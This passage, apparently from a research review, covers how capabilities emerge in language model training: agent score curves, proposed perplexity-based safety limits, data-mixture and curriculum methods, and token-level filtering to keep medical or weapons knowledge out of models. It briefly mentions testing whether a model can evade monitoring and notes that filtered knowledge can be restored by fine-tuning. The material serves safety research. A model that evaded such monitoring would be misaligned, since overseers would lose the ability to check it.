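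*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid/*t*)^β).

*S*_max is the ceiling, *t*_mid is the time the score takes to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If *t*_mid is two hours and β is 1, an agent reaches 75% of its ceiling after six hours and 86% after 12.

The curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the scores for the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. This was a fairly easy target, because the models' average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12.

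The researchers explain the curve with a theory in which each task consists of many parts, and finishing some parts helps the agent unlock others. Progress is slow at first because little is finished, and slow at the end because little remains. If *x* is the finished share and what matters is the logarithm of time, then

d*x*/d(ln *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*),

and the log-sigmoid curve is the solution. Nam and colleagues' equation for the strength of a single skill has the same form, with ordinary time in place of its logarithm.

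A good fit can't establish that this theory is right, because other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, compared with 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 for three alternatives. Only a straight line in the logarithm of time was clearly worse, at 0.717.

The curve with an error of 0.398, called log-probit, could also come from a process without any unlocking. Suppose an agent solves each task in one jump, no part of a task helps with any other, and the logarithms of the solution times follow a bell curve. The average score would then follow the log-probit curve exactly. Many of the individual tasks did show plateaus and sudden jumps, and the fit improved as the researchers averaged over more tasks. Like the average loss in pretraining, a smooth average score can result from very different patterns of learning on individual tasks, and it can't be used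 to predict when an agent will solve a particular task.

Changing what an agent can remember is a better test of whether experience matters. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after working continuously for 12 hours. When the researchers split the same time into six separate attempts and kept the best result, it scored 36.1. Luck across repeated tries therefore doesn't fully explain the higher score, but this doesn't show that completing one part of a task makes other parts possible, as the theory assumes.

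### Should a safety limit depend on loss?

Developers who can't forecast dangerous skills might instead agree on a general measure of capability and stop at certain values until their safeguards improve. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed text prediction as the measure. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss.

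The loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

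The main attraction of such a limit is that it doesn't depend on forecasting any particular skill, since OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The limit would mark a point beyond which developers should expect surprises. However, it works only if models with higher loss are generally less capable, and RL can break that relation.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this objection for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures with which Kaplan compared loss and a general index of capability:

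| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The same problem appears with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost equal losses while their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could game a loss limit, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them to rely more on RL.

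Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 20, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, so their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises both objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but still considers the measure useful. He also points out that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

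The evidence favors using loss as one of several triggers for testing. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to expect new skills and test more thoroughly, but testing after RL is still needed when loss holds steady. According to IT之家, Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

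Developers have different rules on when to test for dangerous capabilities. Some have published safety frameworks that name these capabilities in advance and set out how and when to test for them, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to go further and require companies to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it.

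Assessments at those points would not detect a skill that appears in the middle of a run until the run is over. To get a warning during the run, a developer has to test at intervals shorter than the lead time. In Howe's 30 runs, the median lead was 975 steps, so someone who checked for the previous-token head every 2,000 steps would have seen it before the skill appeared only about half the time.

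Tests can also become too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some upper bound. A low score on a hard test can support such a claim, but a test can't be used this way once it is easy enough for the model to score highly. As with unlearning, fine-tuning a copy of the model before each test would make a low score more reassuring.

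## Steering skills through the choice and order of training data

Developers can add data that teaches a skill they want a model to have, move that data to a different point in training, or remove data that teaches a skill they don't want. Most steering methods change both the content and the order of the data, so it is hard to tell which change helped. In experiments that separate the two, content usually matters more.

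### Estimating which skills help others

In *Skill-it!*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) proposed an early method for choosing data according to how skills depend on each other. They define a skill by a set of examples, where training on some of them must lower the loss on the rest. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model needs no more data in total to learn B from an even mixture of both than from B alone. Half of the mixture is examples of A, so these must help the model learn B at least as much as the examples of B they replace.

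These relations form a skill graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A helps in learning B. To find the arrows, the researchers train copies of the model for the same number of steps, one on each skill and one on each pair. If the copy trained on A and B has a lower loss on B than the copy trained only on B, they draw an arrow from A to B and weight it by the difference. With 23 skills, this takes 23 runs on single skills and 253 on pairs. In a version that needs less compute, they use only the single-skill runs and draw an arrow from the trained skill to every other skill on which the loss falls.

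One arrow runs from English to Spanish. A model trained equally on writing and answering questions in both languages had a 4.1% lower loss on writing Spanish questions than a model trained only on that task, though it saw a quarter as many examples of it. Other arrows are less intuitive. A model learned the units digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps if it also practiced the tens digit, even though the tens digit doesn't affect the units digit.

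Categories that look like skills to a person may be useless for choosing training data. Grouping a set of instructions by type produced a graph with 97% of all possible arrows, meaning that nearly every group helped every other. Grouping legal texts by source produced only 4%. Neither graph gives much reason to prefer one group over another. The graph is more useful when it falls between these extremes, as it did for the task types in Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks (43%).

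### Changing the mixture as losses fall

Skill-It, the method built on these graphs, recalculates the data mixture after every round of training. The share of skill *i* is

*p*ᵢ ∝ exp(η Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*L*ⱼ),

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from *i* to *j*, *L*ⱼ is the loss on skill *j* summed over the last few rounds, and η sets how strongly the mixture reacts. A skill gets a large share if its own loss is high or if it helps with other skills whose loss is high.

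Suppose that writing English questions helps with writing Spanish ones with weight 0.5, that each skill helps itself with weight 1, and that η is 0.5. If only the latest losses count, the shares change as follows:

| | Loss, English | Loss, Spanish | Share, English | Share, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.0 | 3.0 | 56% | 44% |
| Later | 0.5 | 2.5 | 41% | 59% |

English gets the larger share of the training data at first, even though its loss is lower, because learning English also helps the model with Spanish. Once the model has mostly learned English, the data shifts to Spanish.

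The largest gains came on an artificial task in which the model follows a chain of assignments such as "b = not y". With Skill-It, the model reached an average accuracy of 99.3% over the five steps of the chain, about 37 percentage points higher than with random sampling and 10 higher than with examples ordered from easy to hard. On 23 types of task from Natural Instructions, Skill-It lowered average loss by only 3.2% compared with random sampling.

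When the goal was to improve a single skill, most of the benefit came from choosing the right related tasks. Skill-It's changing mixture reduced the loss on Spanish questions by 5.3% compared with training on that task alone, while a fixed, even mixture reduced it by 4.1%. For stance detection (deciding whether a text supports or opposes something), the reductions were 13.6% and 11%.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues also used the method to mix seven sources of ordinary text for a model with three billion weights. The model did better after a billion extra tokens of this mixture than after three billion drawn evenly from the sources, but the accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. The researchers calculated the mixture only once, so this result doesn't involve the order of the data.

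### Other mixture methods

Other methods estimate the value of each source differently. DoReMi favors sources on which the model lags behind a reference model. DoGE favors sources whose gradients align with the combined gradient of all sources. Data Mixing Laws fits a formula to several complete training runs, each with a different fixed mixture.

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared these methods and Skill-It on six combinations of sources, such as books, code and Wikipedia, using models with 160 million weights. No method consistently beat sampling every source equally, which needs no extra training runs. Each did worse than equal sampling on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity. The comparison carries some weight as a criticism of Skill-It because Mayee Chen is the first author of both papers.

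The methods that adjust the mixture during training all assume that the loss on source *i* after the next round is

*L*ᵢ(next) = *L*ᵢ(now) − *b* Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ.

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the effect of training on source *j* on the loss for source *i*, and *b* is a scale factor. Formulas of this kind fitted real runs well, with an average R² of 0.97. The methods failed because they estimated the effects inaccurately. Skill-It, for example, multiplies the current loss by a graph measured before the run begins. This graph may go out of date, since the influence of one example on another can change sign between stages of training.

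Aioli, the researchers' method, instead estimates the effects during the run, from the mixtures already tried and the losses that followed. It beat equal sampling on all six combinations, but by an average of only 0.27 points of perplexity. It helped more when developers had learned a mixture on a shorter run. Adjusting that mixture during a longer run improved the result in 28 of 30 cases. These experiments measured average loss over the sources, so they don't show whether a better mixture makes any particular skill appear sooner.

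### Dynamic Skill Adaptation

In Dynamic Skill Adaptation, Chen and Yang created new training data for a complex skill instead of mixing existing sources. Their method has five steps:

1. Build a skill graph. They collected skills from an online school syllabus and repeatedly asked GPT-4 which simpler skills a complex one requires. The mathematics graph has 4,907 skills on 14 levels, from preschool to pre-calculus. The social studies graph has 990 skills on nine levels.
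2. Write a textbook. GPT-4 described every skill, with examples, homework and links to the skills that come before it.
3. Write exercises. GPT-4 received randomly chosen sets of skills and wrote problems that require all of them, 3.8 skills per problem on average.
4. Train in graph order. The model studied the textbook from the lowest level to the highest, then moved on to the exercises.
5. Revise the exercises during training, according to how well the model is learning each one.

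For the last step, Chen and Yang tracked the average loss on each exercise and how much that loss varied between passes through the data. They also trained the model on deliberately incorrect exercises to find out what loss and variation to expect from errors. They then sorted the real exercises:

| Loss on the exercise | Variation | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| As high as on incorrect exercises, or higher | Low | They remove it as a probable error |
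| Above average, but lower than on incorrect exercises | Moderate | GPT-4 writes more exercises like it |
| Below average | Low | It counts for less, and GPT-4 combines it with other easy exercises to make harder ones |
| Any other pattern | Any | It stays as it is |

A correct exercise that is far too hard for the model could look exactly like an incorrect one, so the filter may also remove some of the hardest exercises.

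The complete mathematics data came to only 4.5 million tokens, and the social studies data to 0.9 million. The tests were the pre-calculus questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and 1,430 multiple-choice questions in social studies. These are the accuracies before and after training, in percent:

| Model | Pre-calculus | Social studies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.8 → 16.5 | 53.0 → 72.8 |
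| Mistral, 7 billion | 4.6 → 18.6 | 62.0 → 75.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 1.1 → 18.8 | 58.9 → 78.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 2.6 → 22.6 | 76.2 → 87.9 |

The strongest specialized baseline, a DeepSeekMath model with seven billion weights, scored 16.8% on pre-calculus. GPT-4, which wrote the textbook and exercises, scored 29.8% on pre-calculus and 95.0% in social studies. The gains therefore come partly from transferring a stronger model's ability to weaker ones. They probably don't come from memorized test questions, because the smallest Llama model also improved from 20% to 52% on problems that used 200 newly invented operations.

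To find out what each part of the method contributed, Chen and Yang added the parts one at a time to the smallest Llama model:

| Training | Pre-calculus | Social studies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 53.0 |
| Textbook | 5.2 | 63.5 |
| Textbook in graph order | 8.2 | 68.0 |
| The same, plus exercises | 12.4 | 70.5 |
| The same, plus revision of the exercises | 16.5 | 72.8 |

Graph order accounts for 3.0 of the 15.7 points gained in pre-calculus and 4.5 of the 19.8 gained in social studies, or about a fifth in each case. The rest came with the material GPT-4 wrote. Even the last row doesn't isolate the benefit of selecting exercises, because the revision also added new ones.

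A separate test of order gave larger differences. After training on only the textbook, the smallest Llama model scored 8.2% on pre-calculus with graph order, 3.2% with the reverse order, and between 3.0% and 4.8% with three random orders. The largest model scored 14.6% with graph order, 6.2% with the reverse order, and between 5.8% and 9.5% with the random orders.

Chen and Yang conclude that models learn better when prerequisites come first, but forgetting could also explain their pre-calculus result. Pre-calculus is the last level of the graph, so a model trained in graph order is tested right after training on that level. A model trained in reverse order starts with pre-calculus and then trains on 13 other levels, so it could forget some of what it learned before the test. Shuffling the lower levels while keeping pre-calculus last could separate the two explanations. Forgetting explains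 the social studies result less well, since some of those questions came from third-grade quizzes.

### Training on the skills a model lacks

Chen and Yang started every model on the same textbook and exercises, whereas *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) first identifies the skills a particular model lacks. In its method, STAT, the student model answers 1,000 questions from MATH, and another model grades every step. The teacher, a stronger model (GPT-4o-mini), then reads the answers to the questions the student did poorly on and names the skills the student failed to apply.

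The researchers then change the training set in one of two ways. STAT-Sel draws existing training questions in proportion to how often the student lacked the skills those questions require. For STAT-Syn, the teacher writes new questions about the missing skills, and the researchers keep only those on which at least two of the teacher's answers agree.

The skill a model is missing can be quite different from the topic of the question it got wrong. In one example, the student model handled the geometry of an ellipse correctly but failed to solve the equation at the end. Choosing training questions by similarity would give it more questions about ellipses, whereas STAT gives it questions that involve solving equations. The most common gaps were in basic algebra, even though the models had already trained extensively on such problems.

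He, Panigrahi and colleagues tested the method on two models with three billion weights each. The table gives the average of nine scores on mathematics tests, before and after a further stage of RL:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 after RL | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 31.8 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Original training questions | 31.1 | 34.5 | 40.0 | 45.6 |
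| Questions similar to the difficult ones | 32.8 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| STAT-Sel | 36.5 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| STAT-Syn | 37.2 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 48.4 |

The comparison with similar questions is the most useful because both approaches respond to the same failures and use training sets of the same size. STAT-Sel kept a lead of about two to three points after RL. On MATH alone, it raised Llama's score from 44.0 to 51.5 before RL, while training on the original questions raised it only to 44.8.

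Small tests exaggerate the average gain somewhat. Nearly a third of the 6.7 points that Llama gained from STAT-Syn came from solving six more questions on two competition papers, with 64 attempts allowed per question, but the other scores also rose. STAT changes which skills the model practices without setting their order, so its success is evidence for choosing content based on the model's errors. Chained problems in RL also change what a model practices, and they had a similar advantage over ordinary problems.

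### The same text in a different order

Testing the effect of order alone requires using the same data in every run. Elgaar and Amiri did this for pretraining, comparing random order with text sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. The models went through the same phases whatever the order, and the main differences appeared late in training, in small models.

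With random order, the loss of the smaller models fell and then rose again before the end of the 300-billion-token run. At the same time, the readouts of models with up to 160 million weights began to degenerate as Godey and colleagues had described. Models trained on sorted text largely avoided this. The advantage of sorting had almost disappeared at 410 million weights, and a billion-weight model showed only small differences between the orders. Experiments that stop after 10 to 60 billion tokens would miss the effect, because the orders still gave similar results by then.

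Elgaar and Amiri also reversed one of the orders, putting the text with the most varied verbs first. This removed much of the gain in accuracy. But the readout still ended up in better condition than with random order, which suggests that sorting in either direction gave some protection.

The orders affected individual skills unevenly. Starting with less varied verbs improved accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about nine percentage points on average, though not at the model size of 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at least three" by about 14 points. Sorting also changed when the model saw each source. The frequency order, for instance, put much of the computer code early and much of the web text late. The experiment therefore shows that order can matter in small models, but not that the difficulty of the language is the reason.

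A more controlled sequence comes from Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*. They used a language model to write 23.4 billion tokens of text for five stages of childhood, based on school curricula for children up to about age ten. They then trained models with 135 million weights on the stages in order, on all the stages mixed together, or on a single stage. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the scores for following instructions:

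| Training data | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages, mixed | 4.16 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.46 |
| All stages, in order | 3.73 | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.78 |
| Stage 4 only | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.34 | 3.55 |

Training in order produced the best result on the last stage but clearly weakened performance on the first. Order mostly shifted competence from early skills to late ones, since the average over all five stages was almost the same with mixed data (3.72) as with ordered data (3.67).

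Kalyan and colleagues count it as a benefit that ordered training also helped with stages the model hadn't reached yet. After the first two stages, for example, the ordered model scored 2.98 on Stage 4 and the mixed model 2.84. However, the ordered model had just finished the second stage, which is closer to Stage 4 in vocabulary and difficulty than the first. Its advantage could therefore come from recent practice, and there was no run in the reverse order to check this. The same doubt applies to Chen and Yang's pre-calculus scores.

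Of the early skills, physical development and digital literacy declined most over the sequence. Both have few arrows to later skills in the study's skill graph. A plausible explanation is that later stages give the model little practice in them, whereas counting and reading come up repeatedly. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison is based on only two skills, and one language model wrote the data, drew the graph and graded the answers.

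If recent training data matters this much, developers should put the data for the skills they care about most near the end of training, and keep some earlier data in the mixture to prevent forgetting. They already do the first of these in midtraining.

### Narrow skills that need broad data

Training a model on one skill alone can fail to produce a model with only that skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found one such case in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Their networks read 64 bits and learned four simple tasks. In each task, the network determines whether an odd number of four particular bits are 1. In a composite task, it does the same for all 16 of those bits together.

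Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task, usually within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on only the composite task had learned it after two billion examples. Each batch contained the same number of composite examples in both cases, so a shortage of them didn't cause the failures.

There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the simple tasks doesn't have to search for all 16 bits, because it can combine four answers it can already compute. The broad data works as a curriculum even though all five tasks are mixed together from the start. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task faster than networks with one, as expected if the second layer combines results from the first.

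The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that developers can train some specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, without broad text data. Parity is also an extreme case. In most practical tasks, partial knowledge helps, so narrow training should make at least some progress.

An alternative is to train a broad model and then remove everything except the wanted skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark removed neurons from networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks. In many networks, after they removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one task, a little further training still recovered some performance on the other. Adding a penalty that pushed unneeded groups of weights towards zero separated the tasks more reliably. When they specialized a Llama model with a billion weights in Python code, removing neurons at random worked about as well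 as removing the least relevant ones, after a little more training. This suggests that the model's Python skills weren't confined to one set of neurons.

### Keeping a skill out of a model

If a dangerous skill is hard to remove from a trained model, developers may prefer to stop the model from learning it. The parity experiment suggests that removing the skill's prerequisites from the training data could work even when examples of the skill remain. But those prerequisites are often useful for other things. For example, keeping a model from learning any chemistry would prevent it from helping to make chemical weapons, but also from helping chemistry students.

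If developers keep the prerequisites and remove only direct examples of the skill, the model may still learn it, because it may need only a few examples and some will slip through any filter. Later training could also produce the skill, since RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Filtering is therefore likely to work best when the unwanted skill depends on a large body of specialized knowledge that few other skills need.

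Rathi and Radford (2026) tested such a case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages. They then either excluded those tokens from the loss, so that the model could read them but didn't learn to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. For comparison, they also tried removing whole documents.

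Filtering out medical tokens did less harm to other skills than filtering out whole documents. Among models with 521 million weights that had the same loss on medical texts, those trained on token-filtered data had a lower loss on biology texts. A document on another subject can contain a few medical sentences, and a document filter has to either keep them or discard the whole document. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

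The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with medical tokens replaced had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is uncertain because the researchers must have extended the trend well beyond the models they trained. Their smallest model should have taken only about 900 times less compute to train than their largest.

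Tests of the 1.8-billion-weight models support the main result without relying on this extrapolation. Models trained with token filtering scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

Surprisingly, the slowdown grew with model size. If a filter removed the same share of examples for every medical skill, each skill would take longer to learn by the same factor, so the quantization model would predict the same slowdown at every scale. The classifier may miss common health vocabulary more often than specialized terms, which would leave almost no examples of the rare skills that a larger model would learn next.

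A slowdown of 7,000 describes learning from the filtered text. Restoring the skill need not take 7,000 times as much effort, because someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on a medical textbook. Rathi and Radford found their filtered models ten times as resistant to such fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. They report a similar factor from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text related to weapons of mass destruction when training a model with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible. A capable model might also use the missing knowledge if someone put it in the prompt.

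In Rathi and Radford's experiment, models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though a model with no knowledge of a subject might not recognize the requests it should refuse. Earlier studies of toxic language had found that removing too much of it from pretraining made correct refusals harder to teach. Medicine's distinctive vocabulary may make its questions easy to recognize even for a model that can't answer them.

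Other unwanted skills are learned from less distinctive data. A model could learn manipulation from novels, advertisements and ordinary conversations, and no classifier could remove all of these without ruining the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. It also notes that filtering very large datasets is expensive, that filters make errors, and that filtering can lower the quality of the data.

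Some developers still filter training data mainly for purposes other than steering skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters that removed duplicates, sexually explicit material and sensitive personal data from a new model's pretraining text. Its developers plan to add filters for individual harms. For now, they teach the model its safety principles after pretraining, when suppressing a skill may leave much of that skill intact.
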